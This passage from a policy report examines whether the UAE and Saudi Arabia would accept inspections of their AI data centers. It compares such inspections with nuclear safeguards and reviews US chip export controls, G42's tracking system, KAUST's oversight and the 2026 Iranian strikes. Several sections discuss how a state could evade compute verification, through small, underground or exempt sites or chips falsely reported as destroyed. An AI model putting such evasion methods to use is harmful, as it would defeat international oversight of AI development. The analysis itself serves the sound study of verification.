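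Government work is harder to accommodate. If a ministry, police force or army used the same data center, a workload check could risk exposing state secrets to inspectors. An agreement could exempt such work, as the standard nuclear agreement lets a state withdraw material from safeguards for some military purposes. Inspectors would then have to take the government's word for what the exempt chips were doing, and a state could run forbidden work on them.

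### Finding undeclared data centers

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that checking known chips cannot rule out training elsewhere. Running a finished model takes relatively few chips, so inspectors who also wanted to control that would have to monitor virtually every relevant cluster.

Complementary access lets the IAEA look for undeclared nuclear work. Its inspectors can take samples outside a suspect building to check for particles of nuclear material. Computing leaves no such particles, so inspectors searching for an undeclared data center would have to look for power lines, cooling equipment and heat, which many ordinary buildings also have.

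*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how small a data center must be to be hard to find. It measures size in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022.

| Size in H100 equivalents | Approximate power | How it looks from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling plant, unusual for a building of this size |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels |
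| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning |

In one test, software that searches satellite images recognized every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their 10-megawatt threshold rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. They could not rule out that a government actively concealing a site could hide 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents, although the upper end would be difficult to hide.

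Utility records could help narrow the search, since a data center draws nearly constant power day and night. But smelters and chemical plants do too, and the Gulf has many of both. Inspectors would also have to get these records from power companies that the host governments largely control.

Inspectors have one advantage with AI chips that they lack with uranium, because neither Gulf state can make advanced chips, whereas Saudi Arabia has uranium in the ground. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all the advanced processors and only three firms make the specialized memory. An inspectorate could start from the manufacturers' sales records and ask each buyer to account for its chips. Saudi Arabia's refusal to let inspectors go wherever they choose would matter less if suppliers could say how many chips had entered the country.

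Those records are incomplete. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide to the companies that own them. Much of the rest is probably traceable, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that something like a million chips would remain unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also does not show which building it is in, and Epoch AI's survey of large data centers had located only 15% of the chips.

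The right to visit a suspect building would still be useful when sales records and satellite images did not match a declaration. Baker and colleagues consider such visits a supplement to other methods, because inspectors first need a reason to suspect a particular place.

| Task | Nuclear counterpart | Where the comparison holds | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and identifying chips | Checks on declared nuclear material | Inspectors compare a random sample with a list | Labels are easier to fake than uranium, and outsiders can use chips without moving them |
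| Checking what chips compute | Seals and cameras; environmental sampling | Equipment on site can record activity between visits | Work leaves no lasting residue, and the evidence may itself be secret |
| Finding undeclared data centers | Complementary access | Inspectors need leads from outside the declared sites | Small data centers look ordinary, but chip supplies are easier to trace than uranium ore |

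### Who would have to agree

The UAE's nuclear plant belongs to a state-owned company, so the government and the owner could hardly disagree about admitting inspectors. A data center may involve several parties with different interests:

- The host state controls who enters the country and can require companies on its territory to admit inspectors.
- The local owner controls the building, its plans and its power supply.
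- An American cloud company may run the machines and keep the inventory and activity records.
- The tenants, such as AI developers and other businesses, own the models and data and may hold the keys that decrypt them.

Baker and colleagues assume that a government could constrain private companies as part of an agreement. That might be enough for counting chips, because the state can order the owner to open the doors and the operator to produce its list of chips. The state may be less able to make a workload check succeed. Inspectors can use recordings of encrypted network traffic only if they have the key, which a tenant based in California could refuse to hand over.

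Tenants can also leave. After the wartime attacks described below, Amazon told its customers to move their data to other regions. A customer that disliked an inspection agreement could do the same, whereas a nuclear reactor cannot be moved. A Gulf government might therefore refuse inspections it would otherwise tolerate, for fear of losing business to a country without them. It would have less reason to worry if competing countries accepted the same terms.

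The UAE and Saudi nuclear records are evidence only about the host states, not about whether a local technology company, an American cloud provider or an AI developer would cooperate. Most of the technical proposals do not settle this either. Koopmanschap and Barten expressly leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty objections and obstacles, which they say may limit inspections before the technology does.

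### Attacks on Gulf data centers in the 2026 war

Iran attacked American data centers in the Gulf with drones the day after the United States and Israel began striking Iran, according to the Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). The attacks damaged Amazon Web Services sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain, which were still mostly offline more than six months later. In mid-September, Amazon said it could not restore data stored only in one of its three UAE zones, according to Haranas's *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026). The damage had also effectively disabled its Bahrain region.

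In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). Amazon has confirmed damage in the UAE and Bahrain, but not in Saudi Arabia.

The strikes on Gulf data centers were deliberate. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) describes a strategy of responding to military force with economic damage. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that the sites became targets because the U.S. military also used them. If that is right, an inspection that revealed which halls were used for government work could help an attacker choose targets.

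The UAE has since begun to change its plans. In May 2025 it announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus near Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI as the expected first tenant, but OpenAI had not signed a lease by mid-September 2026. That month six people told Reuters that the UAE was "quietly" revising the project because of the war (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that the new plan would replace the single campus, which Iran had named as a target, with a network of smaller, hardened sites. Tom's Hardware reported that the government was also considering underground data centers.

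Satellites could still find smaller sites. If the UAE divided 5 gigawatts equally among 50 sites, each would use 100 megawatts, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect sites a tenth that size. Building underground would hide sites more effectively than making them smaller. Wasil and colleagues list underground construction as a way to evade satellites, so a government that built underground to protect its sites from drones would also make its declarations harder to check.

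Neither government appears to have said publicly whether the war has made it less willing to share the layouts or locations of its data centers, but both have clear reasons to be cautious. Under the procedure Avellar and Grunewald propose, companies would upload a layout or rack map before each visit. A stolen copy could show an attacker where the most chips are, and plans of the power and cooling systems would be even more useful to the attacker. If Iran joined the same agreement, its nationals might also work for the inspectorate.

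Baker and colleagues acknowledge that an enemy could use a list of data centers to choose targets. They reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and they suggest deterrence and physical protection to reduce the danger. The comparison is not very reassuring for the UAE, because each superpower could destroy the other in return, whereas Iran has already attacked Gulf data centers despite the risk of retaliation.

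Keeping locations secret, however, would do little to protect large sites. Iran found its targets without help from an inspectorate, and the UAE had advertised its new campus. The internal layout is more sensitive, but inspectors could read the plans on site and leave them there, as the IAEA does with some design documents. They might also wait until they arrived to choose which racks to check.

The UAE let the IAEA's head tour Barakah soon after the drone strike there, which gives some reason to expect continued cooperation. But Barakah's location is public, and the government wanted international support against attacks on a reactor. It might be less open about a data center whose best protection was that Iran did not know where it was.

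Attacks would also make the chips harder to count. An owner could report several thousand chips as destroyed and move them elsewhere, and inspectors might have to search a burned-out building to check the report.

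## Controls both states have accepted on AI chips and data centers

Companies in the UAE and Saudi Arabia have accepted American conditions to buy AI chips, though no treaty inspector has ever counted the chips in either country's data centers. These conditions are the most direct evidence of how either state treats outside checks on its computing power.

Since 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, has required a license to export advanced AI chips to the UAE or Saudi Arabia, and it can attach conditions to each license. In July 2026 it dropped the requirement for some buyers in the UAE. BIS normally keeps license terms confidential, so outsiders know what each company promised mainly from press releases, officials' testimony and the accounts of paid advisers.

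### The UAE's commitments from 2023 to 2025

Most of the Emirati commitments come from G42, Abu Dhabi's leading AI company. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser. In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company would phase out hardware purchases from Huawei, which had supplied it with servers and other data center equipment (Fortune, 2023).

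Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 the following April and took a seat on its board. The deal came with an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which the two companies drew up in consultation with the US and UAE governments. The agreement sets binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. It also gave Microsoft the right to audit how G42 used the technology, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026).

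The full text of the agreement does not appear to be public, and public accounts do not specify whether Microsoft's auditors may enter G42's buildings. Microsoft is also a less independent inspector than the IAEA, because it owns part of G42 and sells it cloud services.

G42's decision on Huawei contrasts with the F-35 dispute, in which the UAE reportedly refused to remove Chinese equipment from its phone networks. The UAE could buy French fighters instead, but it had no equally good substitute for American AI chips. Huawei remained in the UAE, however. Its cloud division began offering AI models there and in Saudi Arabia in April 2026, according to *Verifying the Stack* (2026), a white paper from the American consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal.

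During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the two governments announced a framework for cooperation on AI. It provides for the 5-gigawatt campus described in the previous section and would let the UAE receive up to 500,000 of Nvidia's latest chips a year, TNW reports. The embassy says the two countries are aligning their regulations and security protocols to protect AI models, chips and data. Public descriptions of the framework only outline its security terms and mention no right for American officials to enter a data center.

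In October 2025 the Trump administration approved chip exports to the UAE only for American companies such as Oracle. G42, which was left out, responded by advertising its "gold-standard" security measures, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. It received its own approval in November, for up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The UAE's ambassador in Washington said in May 2026 that the first batch had arrived.

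That approval covers only 7% of the yearly maximum under the framework. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) estimates that 35,000 chips would fill a 100-megawatt data center. At the same ratio, the full 5-gigawatt campus would hold about 1.75 million. The UAE had good reason to satisfy Washington about the first shipment because it hoped for many more.

### G42's tracking system

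G42 keeps American chips under security rules that it developed with guidance from both governments and calls a Regulated Technology Environment. The rules cover who can enter the site or log in to the machines, how G42 screens staff and records activity, and how it separates restricted work from other work. AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, a company press release, says these rules would govern the chips approved in November 2025.

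In early 2026 G42 announced a more ambitious system, the Assurance Compute Framework. It has two main parts:

- A "Common Operating Picture" would continuously show where the American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorized.
- Cryptographic tracking would record how customers use the chips, down to individual tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process.

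Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a congressional hearing in February 2026 that the system could give American policymakers "total transparency" about who was using G42's clusters. He called it voluntary. TNW contrasts this with the usual practice, in which Washington tightens controls and companies look for ways around them.

If the system works as described, it could reveal banned customers using the chips over the internet, which a chip count would miss. G42, an Emirati company, offered to let a foreign government monitor how the chips are used. That complicates the expectation, based partly on the F-35 dispute, that the UAE would accept hardware checks but resist supervision of how it uses the hardware.

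But G42 would operate the system that produces the evidence, so American officials would need a way to confirm that the system covered every chip and that nobody had altered its records. Neither the company nor the embassy mentions visits by outsiders for this purpose. It is also unclear from the public descriptions how much of the system was running by late 2026. G42 describes what it intends to build, while the embassy describes a pilot in which the company already tracks "every 'token' and workload".

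#### The US export control officer

BIS also keeps an export control officer in the UAE, who works with Emirati authorities to stop traders from diverting sensitive American goods through the country's ports and free zones. Such officers carry out end-use checks, visiting foreign buyers to see whether goods are at the location listed in the paperwork.

This is the clearest case of an American official stationed in the UAE whose work can include looking at imported technology. But the job covers far more than AI chips, and no published text gives the officer the right to enter data centers. The UAE also hosts American customs officers at a "preclearance" facility in Abu Dhabi, where they inspect travelers bound for the United States and enforce US law. The embassy cites the facility as part of the country's "track record of trust".

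### The July 2026 export rule

On July 10, 2026, BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, the category for close US partners, and removed it from two groups that face extra restrictions. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, the text published in the Federal Register, contains no clause on site visits.

The rule does not free all chip exports to the UAE. Buyers there still need a license unless the final recipient and every end user belong to one of three groups:

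| Buyer | What it may receive without an individual license | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the defense ministry and armed forces | Advanced AI chips and many other sensitive goods | Excludes state-owned companies, contractors and grantees |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | The same | No expiry date |
| G42 and Core42, its cloud computing business | Advanced AI chips only | Lapses on April 6, 2027 |

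G42 and Core42 can keep their status beyond that date if they "become U.S. companies" or obtain a fresh approval. *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that the rule does not define that phrase. It could require an American majority shareholder or only a new legal entity registered in the United States.

To get a new approval, a company asks BIS for an advisory opinion. The commerce secretary, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser, has 30 days to decide. BIS says it will consider US security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record". G42 therefore has a reason to keep its tracking system working, even though the rule does not mention that system. BIS also promised to look favorably on license applications involving MGX,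 an Abu Dhabi company that invests in AI.

#### Whether the rule reduced American oversight

Just Security argues that G42 can now buy chips without the security conditions that Commerce placed on licenses for earlier shipments, including limits on Chinese customers' remote access to Emirati data centers. It adds that the UAE appears to have made no new security commitments in return. On this view, Washington gave up its best means of finding out what happens inside those data centers.

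Morgan Lewis describes a more limited change. Exporters must still obey the general rules against forbidden uses and users, and they may not ship goods knowing that a violation is likely. The rule also does not cancel the conditions on chips that BIS had already licensed, so those conditions may still apply. The firm expects the security frameworks that Emirati companies built for earlier licenses to shape what US officials ask of other companies in the region.

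Just Security makes the stronger argument on inspection. BIS can use each license to demand reports or visits, and it expects the rule to eliminate about 50 applications a year. General prohibitions restrict what a buyer may do but give no one the right to check. The April deadline restores some of the lost leverage over G42 and Core42, but it does not apply to the Emirati government, whose own computers would probably be the hardest for inspectors to access.

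#### What has happened since

In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to TNW. Another option was a new company based in the United States. G42 declined to comment, and the report said that no one had made a final decision. American investors, including Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake, already own part of G42, so the talks concerned control.

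Chinese remote access, one of Just Security's main concerns, has since become harder. A US rule in force since November 19 requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). The rule restores a limit on who may use the chips, but enforcing it still requires knowing who the customers are.

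### Saudi Arabia: Humain and KAUST

Humain, a company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, leads the kingdom's AI program. It aims to build 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity by 2030 and 6 gigawatts by 2034, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia*.

In November 2025, during the crown prince's visit to Washington, the United States and Saudi Arabia signed a Strategic AI Partnership. The partnership linked easier chip exports to Saudi investment in American technology, according to Middle East AI News (*US approves Blackwells for G42, HUMAIN; US-Saudi summit news*). On November 19, the Commerce Department approved chip sales to both Humain and G42 (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). Each company could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s.

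Both approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* did not spell out. BIS was still "engaging" with the companies about the requirements and promised to monitor compliance continuously, which it could do through visits or entirely through paperwork. The Middle East Institute, a Washington research institute, urged the department in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) to publish the terms so that other Gulf buyers would know what to expect.

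Humain received at least some of the chips in December 2025, and Saudi government services reportedly began using them, according to Just Security. The company had talked of acquiring 600,000 chips over three years, and the approval covered about 6% of that number.

The July 2026 rule left Saudi Arabia out, and Saudi buyers still needed licenses when it took effect. Just Security expects Saudi Arabia to seek the same status as the UAE, and Morgan Lewis expects the Emirati rule to serve as a template for other Gulf states. The administration has dropped plans to replace the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era system that sorted countries into tiers, so each government has to make its own case.

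#### An outside overseer at a Saudi university

The best-documented Saudi example is Shaheen III, a research supercomputer that belongs to the King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST). In June 2026, the section of it that uses AI chips was the fastest supercomputer in the Middle East and ranked 22nd in the world. The American license required controls on who uses the machine, what they use it for, and the AI models they run. A private consultant approved by the Commerce Department oversees the project.

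That consultant is Alvarez & Marsal, which calls the arrangement perhaps "the most demanding compliance framework ever applied to an AI deployment". The firm discloses that it works on the KAUST project and that its specialists, while at another firm, helped design G42's Regulated Technology Environment. It also wants US policy to make the consultant's role permanent, so its praise is not independent evidence. The firm does not claim that the results will generalize easily, and it says both projects had unusual advantages, including commitment from heads of state and individually negotiated licenses.

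KAUST adapted a committee that had reviewed research projects since 2009 so that it also checks users, AI models and data. KAUST's *GPU/Export-Controlled Component Procurement Procedure* also applies to single chips for desktop workstations. Anyone at the university must send a request to its export compliance and procurement teams before ordering a high-performance chip. This is a domestic control, like the Emirati nuclear regulator's inspections, but it gives an outside inspector records to compare with the hardware.

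Oversight of large projects, as Alvarez & Marsal describes it, includes continuous monitoring, regular hardware inventory checks and reports to the US government. Such checks would normally involve people on site, but no public account establishes how often the consultant enters KAUST's machine room. Saudi Arabia refuses the Additional Protocol, yet a Saudi institution has accepted an outside overseer that needed a foreign government's approval. The overseer is a private firm, which may be easier to accept than a foreign official.

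### On-site reviews in the validated end-user program

The United States already has a program with a written right to enter foreign data centers. The validated end-user program, which BIS extended to data centers in September 2024, lets approved foreign operators receive chips at a named address without a license for each shipment. According to Nixon Peabody (2024), an American law firm, data centers in China and other countries under US arms embargoes cannot apply. The program is therefore open to data centers in the Gulf.

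Applicants must sign a statement agreeing to "on-site reviews by U.S. Government officials" to check compliance with the terms of the approval. CustomsMobile, an unofficial online copy of the regulations, still showed this requirement in June 2026. Under Bureau of Industry and Security guidance, an approval may also involve assurances from the host government, strict physical security and special reporting duties.

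These terms are closer to a safeguards agreement than anything else in the chip trade, because the operator agrees in advance to visits and the condition is public. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the program as voluntary.

G42 and Humain do not appear to have joined the validated end-user program. Both needed separate approval in November 2025, which they should not have needed if their data centers had standing approval under the program. KAUST's machine runs under its own license. This evidence does not rule out that a smaller Gulf operator has joined. The July 2026 rule then allowed G42 to receive chips without a license and without the written consent to visits that the program would have required.

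| Measure | Who checks | Physical visits | Are the terms public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft-G42 assurance agreement, 2024 | Microsoft | Audit rights; access to buildings not specified | Only in summary |
| US-UAE AI framework, 2025 | The two governments | None mentioned | Only in outline |
| Chip approvals for G42 and Humain, 2025 | BIS | Unknown | No |
| G42's tracking system, 2026 | G42, which would share information with US officials | None mentioned | Only the company's description |
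| US export control officer in the UAE | BIS | End-use visits to buyers; no published right to enter data centers | Not for data centers |
| UAE export rule, 2026 | BIS decides which companies qualify | No clause on visits | Yes |
| KAUST's supercomputer license | A consultant approved by Commerce | Likely, but not confirmed | No |
| Validated end-user program for data centers, 2024 | US officials | Yes, with consent in advance | Yes, but neither G42 nor Humain appears to have joined |

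### What the two governments have said about AI oversight

In 2023 both governments joined the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union agreed in general terms to work together on the risks of advanced AI. At a summit in Seoul the next year, G42 and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute signed voluntary safety commitments alongside American, European and Chinese companies. Neither document gives foreign inspectors access to data centers.

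Six governments, including those of France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026; the United States did not. Even if the UAE or Saudi Arabia signed, that would be weak evidence that it would accept inspections. TNW reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the declaration promises outside testing "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines or common risk limits.

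Emirati officials discuss AI security mainly as a matter between the UAE and the United States. The UAE embassy's account of the partnership quotes Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba: "The UAE is all in on American tech. We are not hedging." It calls the 2025 framework a new "gold standard", the phrase used for the UAE's nuclear terms, and says the partnership continues the country's record of protecting American nuclear technology. The nuclear commitment it cites is the 123 agreement with Washington. It does not mention the IAEA or the Additional Protocol, or suggest a multilateral inspectorate for AI.

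The UAE joined Pax Silica, an American-led group, in January 2026. Its members, which include Japan, South Korea and Britain, cooperate on AI supply chains. G42 offers its tracking system as a model for the other members, and Helberg has said it might be extended across the group. If other members adopted the system and shared the results, the UAE would have accepted a check by several governments. So far G42 has described the system as a way to reassure American regulators.

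### Do the chip controls repeat the nuclear contrast?

On November 19, 2025, the Commerce Department authorized the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy the same number of chips under the same published conditions, though the confidential terms might differ. There is no public sign that Saudi Arabia held out for weaker terms, although the two countries' nuclear records would suggest that it would.

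The UAE's conduct since then resembles its conduct in 2009. It offered more than the published rules required and presented the offer as an example for others. Much less is public about how Humain shows that it meets its conditions. That could reflect Saudi reluctance, but G42 also had more to prove, because its past ties to Huawei had alarmed Washington and it had already lost out in the October round of approvals. Saudi Arabia relies heavily on American chips but has kept warmer ties with Chinese companies than the UAE has, according to Semafor.

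BIS justified the July 2026 rule partly by the UAE's close military and commercial ties with the United States, and it praised the UAE's help in the war with Iran. It also cited Emirati export controls, but Emirati officials enforce those, so the rule does not show that the UAE is more willing to be inspected. Just Security suggests that the Trump family's financial ties to G42's chairman may also have contributed to the rule. At the February hearing, Democrats had raised similar questions about the earlier chip approvals, and Helberg rejected the suggestion that the UAE had obtained technology it could not otherwise have had. TNW notes that no one has made a finding of misconduct.

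Chip controls also followed a different sequence from nuclear safeguards. The UAE's duties to the IAEA grew as it built reactors, until routine inspections covered the whole program. G42 accepted its main commitments on chips while it was still waiting for large deliveries, and its formal obligations then became lighter. Saudi Arabia, which had a weaker nuclear inspection regime, remained under the stricter chip licensing system.

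Both countries have reason to accept checks as long as they need more chips. American control over cloud services also makes owning the hardware more attractive. In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so it disabled both models for every customer. Access had begun to return by July. Alvarez & Marsal argues that a company running its own chips in a secured building does not face the same risk.

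### An ally's checks and a multilateral inspector

American chip controls are meant mainly to stop China and other outsiders from getting American technology through the Gulf. The host government can therefore cooperate as a partner, without admitting that its own conduct needs watching. An inspector under a multilateral treaty would also check whether the host was training forbidden models or hiding chips. The UAE has accepted a good deal of scrutiny aimed at outsiders, but the July rule let its ministries and armed forces buy chips without license conditions.

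Who inspects also matters. The United States is the UAE's main security partner, and American companies built much of the technology in an Emirati data center that American officials would be inspecting. After Iran's attacks, the UAE could reasonably share a floor plan with the United States but withhold it from an international body that might employ Chinese or Iranian nationals.

The United States might object to inspections before either Gulf government did, to protect the secrets of American companies that use the data centers. If it did object, the UAE and Saudi Arabia would gain little by defying the country that supplies their chips.

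In 2009 the UAE accepted international nuclear inspectors partly because the United States wanted buyers of nuclear technology to do so. If the United States made multilateral compute inspection a condition of future chip sales, the UAE and Saudi Arabia would face a similar choice. Both already keep chip records and screen users, which gives them some of the practice they would need and would make inspections easier to carry out. These existing checks are weak evidence that either government would accept such inspections without American pressure.

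Controls built into chips may take part of the decision away from the host states. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress in 2026, would require exported chips to have built-in ways of verifying their location. Its sponsor has spoken of going further, with chips that need a renewable digital license to keep working. A country that bought such chips would accept these checks as part of the purchase, but the purchase would be little evidence of whether it would admit inspectors.

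If G42 came under American control to keep its supply of chips, its American owners would have a large say in whether to open its records to a multilateral agency. The UAE would still decide who could enter the country, but its government's nuclear record would be a less useful guide to how the company would respond to inspection requests.
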